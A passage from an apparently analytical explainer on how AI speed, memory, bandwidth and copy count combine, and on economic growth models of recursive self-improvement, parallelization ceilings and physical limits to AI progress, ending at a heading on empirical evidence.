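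The third method is to average updates to the weights. Each copy calculates how its weights should change based on its own experience, and all the copies then apply the average change. Developers already do this during training, when many chips process different text at the same time. If the errors in the updates are random and independent, averaging a hundred updates reduces the error to about a tenth of that in a single update.

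Genewein and colleagues point out that this works for copies that are alike. If copies have learned separately for a while, the same weight may have a different function in each, and averaging could damage them all. A full update is also as large as the weights, 140 gigabytes for this version of Llama 3, so bandwidth limits how often distant copies can share one.

Averaging also handles conflicting and rare lessons badly. If one office writes dates with the day first and another with the month first, the two updates partly cancel out, but a note can record which office uses which format. If only one copy in a thousand has encountered a problem, its update makes up a thousandth of the average, so a note may pass on the lesson much more effectively.

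## How the four gains combine

For most work, gains in speed, memory, bandwidth and concurrency don't all multiply one another's effects. If engineers made an AI system ten times faster, gave it ten times the memory and bandwidth, and ran ten times as many copies of it, the result would therefore not be 10,000 times as capable at most work.

### Separate tasks and chains of steps

Multiplication works best for a large number of separate tasks, such as answering letters. The number of tasks finished per unit of time is

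throughput = concurrency / latency.

If 100 copies each take five minutes to answer a letter, together they answer 20 letters a minute. Ten times as many copies, each working ten times as fast, answer 2,000 a minute, a hundredfold gain, because the gains in speed and copies multiply.

Tenfold gains in bandwidth and memory do not usually add two more factors of ten. Latency covers the whole time a task takes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026), that includes processing the input, calling tools and communicating with outside systems, as well as generating tokens. If a copy spends four minutes thinking and one fetching records, thinking ten times faster cuts the total from five minutes to 1.4, and fetching ten times faster as well cuts it to half a minute. The system needs the extra bandwidth to cut latency tenfold, but the two gains together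 still make it only ten times faster.

Extra copies can use up extra memory in a similar way. Each copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs about 33 gigabytes for its key-value cache when its context holds 100,000 tokens. Ten times the cache space allows ten times as many copies or ten times as much text per copy, but not both.

Even the gains from speed and copies stop multiplying when steps depend on one another. Suppose a cake takes 20 minutes to mix, 30 to bake and 10 to ice. Ten times as many bakers, each ten times faster, could mix and ice a hundred times as many cakes. But each cake still goes through the three steps in order. Mixing and icing now take 3 minutes instead of 30 and baking still takes 30, so the cake is ready in 33 minutes instead of 60. Having more bakers doesn't shorten that time, and the bakery can sell a hundred times as many cakes only if it also has a hundred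 times as many ovens.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists have a formula for the cases in between, called the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = (Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>

Here *Y* is output and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of each input, both relative to their starting levels. The weights *a<sub>i</sub>* sum to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is very large, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their weighted average. When σ is close to zero, they are perfect complements and output equals the smallest *x<sub>i</sub>*. At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its weight.

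At an elasticity of 0.5, the inner exponent is −1. If four inputs each have a weight of a quarter, raising one of them tenfold raises output from 1 to 1/(0.75 + 0.25/10), or 1.29. The table gives the results for other elasticities and for raising more of the inputs.

| Inputs raised tenfold | Perfect substitutes | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | Perfect complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.25 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1 |
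| Two | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Three | 7.75 | 5.62 | 3.08 | 1 |
| All four | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The column for 0.5 is Amdahl's law in another form. It shows the speedup of a job that divides its time equally among four activities as each in turn becomes ten times faster. The first improvement raises output by only 29%, while the last more than triples it, because by then the one remaining slow activity takes up most of the time. A developer who gains little from one improvement may therefore be wrong to expect little from the others.

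Raising all four inputs tenfold gives a tenfold gain in every column because the weights are assumed to add up to 1. This is reasonable when doubling every input amounts to building a second, identical system next to the first. It is too strict for the letters example, where the gains from faster copies and more copies multiplied to a hundredfold. For all four gains to multiply to 10,000, each input would need a weight of 1 instead of a quarter, so tenfold more memory alone would have to make the system ten times as productive. The experiments on AI agents with memory found no gain close to that size.

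How well the inputs substitute for one another depends on the task. Memory can replace processing when many requests begin with the same long document. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million input tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 when the model processes them afresh and $0.20 when it reuses stored results. This fortyfold saving applies only to text the model has already processed. Running more copies can replace speed when a problem allows many independent attempts, but not when each step needs the result of the last.

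### Balance inside a computer

Computer designers have dealt with complements for decades. An old rule of thumb, also credited to Gene Amdahl, is that a computer needs about one byte of memory and one bit per second of input and output for each instruction it executes per second. By this rule, a machine that executes a billion instructions a second needs about a gigabyte of memory and a gigabit-per-second connection. If its processor were ten times faster and nothing else changed, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

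The parts of a computer improved at different rates. From the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, processors became about 50% faster each year, while the delay in reaching main memory improved by only about 7% a year. Over ten years, those rates make a processor about 58 times faster and its memory about twice as fast. In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee warned that programs would soon hit a "memory wall", beyond which a faster processor would hardly help. Designers delayed the problem, but did not remove it, by putting small, fast memories on the chip itself to hold the data that programs used most often.

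The same imbalance affects the cost of serving language models. An H100 can perform about 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. Generating a single stream of tokens needs only about one operation per byte, because each weight takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition. A single stream therefore leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and the provider has to serve hundreds of streams at once to use it.

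### The price of speed

Serving many streams together slows each one down, so speed and copies compete for the same chips. Anthropic describes its fast mode as the same model with the same quality, configured to favor speed over cost efficiency. Prices from late 2026 show roughly what customers give up for speed. The table combines figures from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and *Fast mode*, and IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Ultrafast service.

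| Service | Speed compared with standard | GPT-6 Astra, per million output tokens | Claude Fable 5.2, per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, for work that can wait | Not specified | $25 | $20 |
| Standard | 1 | $50 | $40 |
| Fast | Up to 2.5 times | $100 | $80 |
| Ultrafast | Up to 6 times for developers, 8 times in OpenAI's coding tool | $300 | Not offered |

Suppose a job needs a million output tokens from Astra and takes six hours at standard speed. For $300, a customer can have one Ultrafast copy finish it in an hour, six standard copies attempt it in parallel for six hours, or twelve batch copies attempt it whenever the provider has spare capacity. If the customer can check the answers and the copies fail in different ways, twelve attempts may be much more valuable than one quick one. If an engineer has to see the result before deciding what to do next, the single fast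 copy is better.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard mode for long tasks that run on their own. OpenAI similarly tells developers not to use its Fast mode for large batch jobs.

Speed became much cheaper during 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude fast mode trades your wallet for speed*, a 2.5-fold speedup cost six times the standard price when Anthropic introduced the mode early in the year. By the end of the year it cost twice as much as standard. These figures are what customers were charged, so part of the fall may reflect competition or a change in profit margins rather than better engineering.

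Even so, customers can increase the number of copies they run far more than the speed of each copy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. The fastest service in the table is at most eight times faster than standard. For now, customers can therefore scale up work that divides well much further than work that depends on a long chain of steps.

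### Doubling speed or doubling staff

For research, the choice between speed and copies depends on the parallel penalty λ. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use a value of 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 researchers to 4,000. At that value, doubling the staff makes research 1.6 times faster. Making every researcher twice as fast doubles the pace of research, as long as nothing else holds the work up, and matching that by hiring would take 2.7 times as many people.

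Speed is therefore worth more than staff at equal cost, but it costs more. A Fast stream produces 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token, so each hour costs five times as much as an hour of a standard stream. Five standard copies speed up research 3.1 times if λ is 0.7, more than the 2.5 times from a single Fast stream, but only 2.2 times if λ is 0.5. The two options are equal at a λ of about 0.57.

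An Ultrafast stream with a sixfold speedup costs 36 times as much per hour as a standard one, so the break-even value of λ is 0.5. That is the bottom of modellers' usual range, so at 2026 prices an automated laboratory on a fixed budget would usually do better to buy more copies. This assumes that generating tokens takes up all the time and money. If the copies spend much of their time waiting for experiments, the case for paying extra for speed is even weaker.

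### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland consider what would happen if speed, numbers and skill all rose together while the supply of chips stayed the same. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
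| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, as after rapid hiring | On a par with the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI copies that think 50 times faster than people. One calendar year would feel like 50 years to these copies, so the company's 10 million chips would seem to run at a fiftieth of their usual speed and do only as much work as 200,000 chips.

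Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match that progress in at most a tenth of a year. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is no larger than the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, so anyone who thinks the first step speeds up progress tenfold should expect about the same from the second, unless today's companies sit at a special point for some reason. Greenblatt's best guess is that the second step speeds up progress by a factor of 20.

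That is a large acceleration, but far below the simple product. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff and 50 times the time, or 2,500 times as many hours of research. Greenblatt and Lifland apply a harsher λ of 0.3 to a workforce this large, which makes the extra staff worth a factor of only 3.2 and the total about 160. The limits imposed by a fixed supply of chips could account for the drop from 160 to 20. Some readers thought the penalty for extra staff should be harsher still. One commenter on *Slow corporations* suggested that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred a factor of ten. Greenblatt replied that even at a λ of 0.4, the harshest value he had heard of, 50 times the staff would be worth about five times the speed, and that AutomatedCorp's staff would also be 50 times faster.

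The argument depends mainly on symmetry between slowing research labour down and speeding it up, which would fail if labour and computing power were complements. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, which would produce far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly more with a hundred times as much, because land would be the limit. Suppose the production function gives labour and computing power equal weights, and computing power stays constant. At an elasticity of 1, a fiftyfold cut in labour makes research 7.1 times slower, and a fiftyfold increase makes it 7.1 times faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut makes research 25.5 times slower, but the same increase makes it only 1.96 times faster. Someone can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would barely double the pace of research.

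Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies are at such a point of balance. In the 12 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, the computing power available for research grew more than ten-million-fold, and progress did not stop for lack of researchers to use it. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips as people but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude that a company staffed by humans would hardly benefit from its faster thinking, and they would be wrong. People have no obvious way of knowing that they aren't in the aliens' position.

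The alien argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human speed is the natural limit. But AutomatedCorp's researchers could use the same argument to predict another large gain from a further fiftyfold increase in labour, and so could their successors. With a fixed number of chips, the gains must eventually run out. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a limit exists and argue only that nobody has shown it to be close.

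Another commenter objected to the example of growing computing power because that growth took years and research methods changed along with it. SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500, and no methods suited to them. If researchers had always been so scarce, they would have automated more of their experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. Part of SlowCorp's failure therefore comes from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp would not gain a matching advantage, although its staff would have plenty of time to adapt. A fair comparison would need a SlowCorp that had always had those limits, and the commenter found it impossible to guess how that company would perform.

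Other differences work in the same direction. People lose time starting a project and switching between tasks, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. The best few researchers may also matter more than the typical one, and NormalCorp already employs some of them. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that anyone worried about the lost time could give SlowCorp two weeks instead of one. Their thought experiment helps check whether someone's expectations are consistent, but it can't supply the elasticity on which the answer depends. Measuring that would require varying the amount of research labour.

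### What a larger amount of thinking buys

A system that does 10,000 times as much thinking may improve its results by far less. In OpenAI's tests of o1, accuracy rose by equal steps each time the amount of thinking doubled. If that pattern held, 10,000 times the thinking would raise accuracy only four times as much as ten times the thinking would.

Search problems give one reason to expect such logarithmic returns. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead along every line takes about 35 times as much work. A computer examining 10,000 times as many positions could search fewer than three moves further. Chess programs do better by ignoring unpromising lines, but the work still multiplies with each extra move. Proofs, plans and computer programs also involve long sequences of choices, and the possibilities multiply in the same way for a thinker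 without good judgement about which to ignore.

If test scores rise logarithmically with more thinking, that does not show that the practical value of thinking does too. Part of the curve's shape comes from the test, because scores cannot exceed 100% and test designers mix easy questions with hard ones. The same gain in score can also differ in value, since moving from 90% to 91% may mean solving one more school exercise or one more problem that had defeated every expert.

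Many tasks also have a threshold below which an improvement is worth almost nothing. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. At 99% reliability per step, the whole job succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. That gain of less than one percentage point per step can determine whether a company can leave the job to a machine. Repeated attempts also magnify small gains. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds rises from 5% to 92%.

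Deadlines create thresholds for speed. OpenAI suggests using its Ultrafast service to answer a shopper's question before they give up on the purchase, and to help repair a system during an outage. If the shopper leaves after ten seconds, cutting the reply time from 60 seconds to 15 gains nothing, but cutting it from 15 to 9 may win the sale. A further cut to one second may add little. Memory has thresholds too, since a model comparing two clauses in a contract needs both available at once.

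Returns to thinking can be logarithmic overall even when each task has a threshold. Suppose 1,000 unsolved problems need anywhere from one hour to ten billion hours of thinking, with a hundred problems in every tenfold range. Each problem stays unsolved until the system reaches its threshold, but every tenfold increase in thinking solves another hundred problems, and every doubling solves about 30.

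The benefit of that doubling depends on which 30 problems they are. It may be small if they are isolated puzzles. But if solving one of them yields a technique that many harder problems require, that could lower the thresholds of all those problems, and a modest increase in thinking would then achieve much more than the logarithmic rule predicts.

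## Models in which gains produce further gains

Extra thinking can solve some of the problems in building AI. A system that solves them can make its successors faster, cheaper to run or more intelligent, and those successors can then improve the next ones. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much each gain helps with the next, compared with how much harder the next gain is to find.

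### The speed explosion

The simplest version of the loop involves only speed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems of human ability then take over their work. If the systems run on the computers they design, the two years become two years of their own, subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The total is

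2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the systems moved to faster hardware continuously, instead of waiting for each full doubling, the limit would come after about 2.9 years.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- AI systems can do all the work of designing faster computers.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before.
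- Building and testing the computers speeds up as much as the thinking does.
- No physical limit stops the doublings.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites studies finding that steady progress has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. So a fixed team of AI engineers would probably need more subjective time for each doubling than for the one before.

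Manufacturing is an even more obvious problem, because the eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours, including the time to make the new chips. Suppose manufacturing adds three months to every doubling, however fast the designers think. The first five doublings then take 27, 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and no later doubling takes less than three. Speed would soon be growing almost sixteenfold a year, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

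Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so the process could still go very far before it stopped. He also notes that Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

### Speed and intelligence

Each generation in Solomonoff's loop only thinks faster, but the statistician I. J. Good had described a loop in 1965 in which each generation thinks better. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

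Chalmers considers a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion logically independent but thinks they would work well together. Suppose each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations would take just under four calendar years, and the last machine would be about a thousand times as fast as the first and 2.6 times as intelligent.

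Good's conclusion does not follow from his premise alone, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin. If the gains were 10 points on some scale, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the machines would improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. An explosion needs something like what Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) takes this thesis as its central question.

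More computing power does not automatically increase intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a simulated society that receives ever more computing power. If the inhabitants and their surroundings all ran faster together, the only change they would notice is that the outside world seemed to slow down. If only the inhabitants ran faster, they could reflect longer on each observation and would probably make better decisions, but they would also get less new information per hour of thought. If the extra power went into adding inhabitants, none of them would become more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

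Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and after that, thinking a million times faster doesn't help. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer can calculate it. Hutter measures intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how well a system achieves its goals across a very wide range of environments. The highest score belongs to an ideal system that no real computer could run. Even near the top of the scale, a tiny advantage might decide which of two competitors wins. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top, though he cannot rule it out.

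He considered an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. Much recent work on the subject concerns this case.

### The growth equation

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. To study whether one could happen, economists use the equation that Charles Jones developed for technology in general:

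d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *R*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, so *A* doubles when developers need half as much computing to reach the same capability. The left side is the rate at which *A* rises. *R* is the amount of research effort, λ is the parallel penalty, and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The symbol β is again the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed research team would improve *A* by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, the team would add the same absolute amount every year, and above 1 that amount would shrink each year.

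Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δR*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>. When people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them companies hire. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* depends on *A*. Suppose it grows in proportion to *A*<sup>η</sup>. If a doubling of efficiency simply lets the chips run twice as many copies, η is 1. If it also makes each copy a better researcher, η is higher. The growth rate is then proportional to

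*A*<sup>λη − β</sup>,

which rises with *A* only if λη is greater than β. Growth therefore accelerates when

*r* = λη/β > 1.

When η is 1 and growth is steady, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is greater than 1, the efficiency gain supplies more than enough extra AI labour for the next round. The table assumes that λ and η are both 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

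| *r* | β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

If *r* is 2, *A* would double infinitely many times within 41 months. If *r* is 0.5, *A* keeps rising by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The speed explosion is the extreme case in which λ and η are 1 and β is zero, which makes *r* infinite.

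*r* determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λη − β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, *r* is still 2, but the first three doublings take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the limit comes after about 75 months instead of 41.

Yudkowsky had earlier compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer. In the first artificial reactor, in 1942, the number was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter for AI too, since a system can install new software much sooner than it can build a chip factory. An *r* above 1 makes the doubling time shrink, whereas a reactor with a constant number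 above one keeps the same doubling time.

The growth equation shows that automating all the design work is not enough to cause the explosion Good expected. If *r* were 0.5, each doubling would take longer than the last even if AI did all the research. An *r* above 1 could also fall later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the loop can weaken if research runs short of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments, so an acceleration may be temporary. It may also be narrow, if AI improves much more at finding efficient algorithms than at other work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

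Developers could also weaken the loop by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates the effect for an *r* above 1. Moving a constant share only delays the explosion. If λ is 1, for example, moving half the researchers doubles the time it takes. But moving a share that rises as AI improves can turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is about 1.4, the share has to reach 47% when *A* has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold.

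### A ceiling on simultaneous research

The equation allows research to go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. Even at a λ of 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many researchers could make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

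Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. It limits how many researchers can do useful work at once. Hiring beyond that limit adds nothing, but better tools can raise the limit.

AI research faces such a ceiling for two reasons. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so a developer with more chips can start more runs but can't finish any single run sooner. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their improvements. They can't escape these limits by testing every possible model at once, because even with single-bit weights, a model with ten trillion of them would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible settings, far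 too many to store or test.

The effect on a software intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases. The growth equation can illustrate them if *R* is the lower of the number of researchers and the ceiling. Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that AI research labour quadruples whenever *A* doubles, so η and *r* are both 2. The ceiling starts equal to the number of researchers, and the first doubling again takes 12 months.

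| How the ceiling rises | Next two doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research labour (*A*<sup>2</sup>) | 6 and 3 months | Explosion, as without a ceiling |
| Faster than technology but slower than labour (*A*<sup>1.5</sup>) | 8.5 and 6 months | Slower explosion |
| At the same rate as technology (*A*) | 12 and 12 months | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling rose more slowly than technology in this example, progress would slow even as the number of AI researchers grew. On this view, an *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

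Automation could raise the ceiling a lot at first. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Cursor's agent swarm, for instance, lost much less work to conflicts after a reorganisation, with the same underlying model. Trammell expects a large jump of this kind but sees no reason for the rise to continue without limit.

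The ceiling applies only to the number of researchers, so progress could still accelerate in other ways. Each copy could develop better judgement about which experiments to run. Unlike human researchers, copies would presumably not leave to found rival companies. Copies today think much more alike than people do, but developers might learn to make their thinking more varied than people's. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein with one Niels Bohr.

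Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises in AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work or interfere with one another. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. The researchers would have to separate the effect of duplication and interference from the problem's growing difficulty, which also makes additional effort less productive.

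### Feedback between sectors

Advances outside software can also increase the supply of AI labour. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the growth equation to a network of sectors in which progress in one helps research in others. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can then run more AIs doing software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

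Loops that are too weak to accelerate growth individually can therefore do so together. Suppose that each doubling of AI research labour leads to 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.3 doublings of chip performance. Software alone has an *r* of 0.8, so its progress would slow down. But better software and better chips both add to the supply of AI labour, so one doubling of labour leads to 1.1 further doublings, and growth accelerates. If the extra output also paid for 0.2 doublings in the number of chips, the total would be 1.3.

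Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The pace of growth depends on how quickly the loops act as well as on their combined strength. A developer can start using a better algorithm within days, but a better chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. If software gains pass the threshold only when combined with chip gains, growth may accelerate much more slowly than the software equation alone suggests.

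### Where speed, copies, bandwidth and memory enter

The growth equation treats all research labour alike, but faster researchers and additional ones contribute differently. If *N* is the number of AI copies and *s* is their speed, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *s* · *N*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>.

Speed has no parallel penalty, because making a researcher faster adds no colleagues to coordinate with. This difference can determine whether the loop accelerates. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7. If every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of copies, *r* is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and progress slows down. If it doubles their speed instead, *r* is 1/0.7, or 1.43, and progress accelerates.

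Two drawbacks of speed offset this advantage. At the prices of late 2026, a sixfold speedup cost 36 times as much per hour, so a developer who used an efficiency gain to buy speed would do no better than one who bought copies at a λ of 0.5. Waiting for experiments also limits the gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. Genewein and colleagues expect digital researchers to face such waits too, because their experiments will need to keep getting larger. They also expect physical work such as chip manufacturing to slow the loop further.

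Bandwidth matters mainly through its effect on λ and Trammell's ceiling. If copies can share results more easily, they duplicate less work, and more of them can be useful at once. When *r* is near the threshold, a small improvement could push it across. For example, with η at 1 and β at 0.55, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise *r* from 0.91 to 1.09.

Better memory is easiest to represent as an increase in *δ*, because researchers who remember earlier results waste less time. If it doubled *δ*, every later doubling of *A* would take half as long, but *r* would stay the same. If *r* were below 1, progress would start faster but still slow down. To change *r*, memory would have to keep making research more productive as *A* rose. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, memory helped agents mostly at the beginning, with no sign of such a continuing effect.

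*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper to run from making it more capable, and argues that neither can sustain an explosion without the other. It compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they increase the number of AI researchers. Efficiency gains alone would leave research held back by the tasks that only people could do, and capability gains alone would leave the number of AI researchers fixed while new ideas got harder to find.

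Genewein and colleagues classify self-improvement by what the AI changes, and name the three kinds after processes in human evolution. In genetic self-improvement, AI produces better code, model designs or chips for its successors. This can increase speed, memory, bandwidth or concurrency, or improve the method of thinking. People can hardly alter their own genes, but AI systems can change their code quickly and precisely, so this kind may matter much more for them than it has for humans.

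Memetic self-improvement corresponds to human culture and works mainly through long-term memory. An AI produces proofs, tools, notes or training examples that save it or other systems from repeating the same thinking. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching for good moves and training on the results, which improved its next search without any change to its basic design.

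Cooperative self-improvement comes from specialisation and relies on concurrency and bandwidth. When members of a group specialise, they free up resources that can support a larger group with more specialists. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with every textbook available. AI teams are still usually made up of copies of one general model with different instructions, so they gain mainly from working at the same time rather than from specialising.

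All three kinds need a reliable way to tell real improvements from apparent ones. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall or go wrong if testing does not keep up, especially once AI systems surpass the people who evaluate them.

### How far progress could go

Infinite growth follows from the equation but is not a realistic forecast. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to slow long before that point and follow an S-shaped curve. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much growth is possible before physical limits flatten the curve. They describe the paper as a rough research note and leave aside regulation and other human constraints.

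| Source of progress | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | 10<sup>13</sup> times |
| Chip technology | 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| Chip production, using solar energy on Earth | 10<sup>5</sup> times |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 10<sup>14</sup> times |

The software estimate assumes that the human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations while learning over a lifetime, and that OpenAI would train GPT-6, which did not yet exist, with about 10<sup>29</sup>. If each operation were equally useful, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the operations needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>. A further factor of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> allows for improvements on the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not search for the best possible learning method. The total ranges from 10<sup>9</sup>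 to 10<sup>17</sup>, and 10<sup>13</sup> is simply the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics, because Landauer's limit sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit of information. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, compared with about 10<sup>13</sup> in early 2025. Current chip technology allows only about a 200-fold improvement, so most of the gain would require new kinds of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

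Energy is the limit on chip production. AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote, and they suggest that its share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times, and capturing all the Sun's output would multiply it by another billion.

Multiplying the factors gives 10<sup>19</sup> for software and chip technology together. Adding chip production raises the total to 10<sup>24</sup> with energy from Earth, or 10<sup>33</sup> with all the energy of the Sun.

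Software's factor of 10<sup>13</sup> is about 43 doublings. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the growth equation implies that all 43 would take 41 months, and the last about 15 seconds. No AI could design, run and learn from a serious training experiment in 15 seconds, so delays would slow the loop well before software reached its physical limit. If each doubling took at least a month, all 43 would take just over six years, provided *r* stayed at 2 throughout.

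## Evidence on whether AI research speeds itself up

No company has yet handed all its research to AI systems while keeping its stock of chips fixed. Estimates of *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, therefore come mostly from years when people did the research. In 2026, outsiders could also look for an effect of AI on the pace of progress, because AI systems had taken over enough of the research at a few companies.

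### Estimates from past software progress

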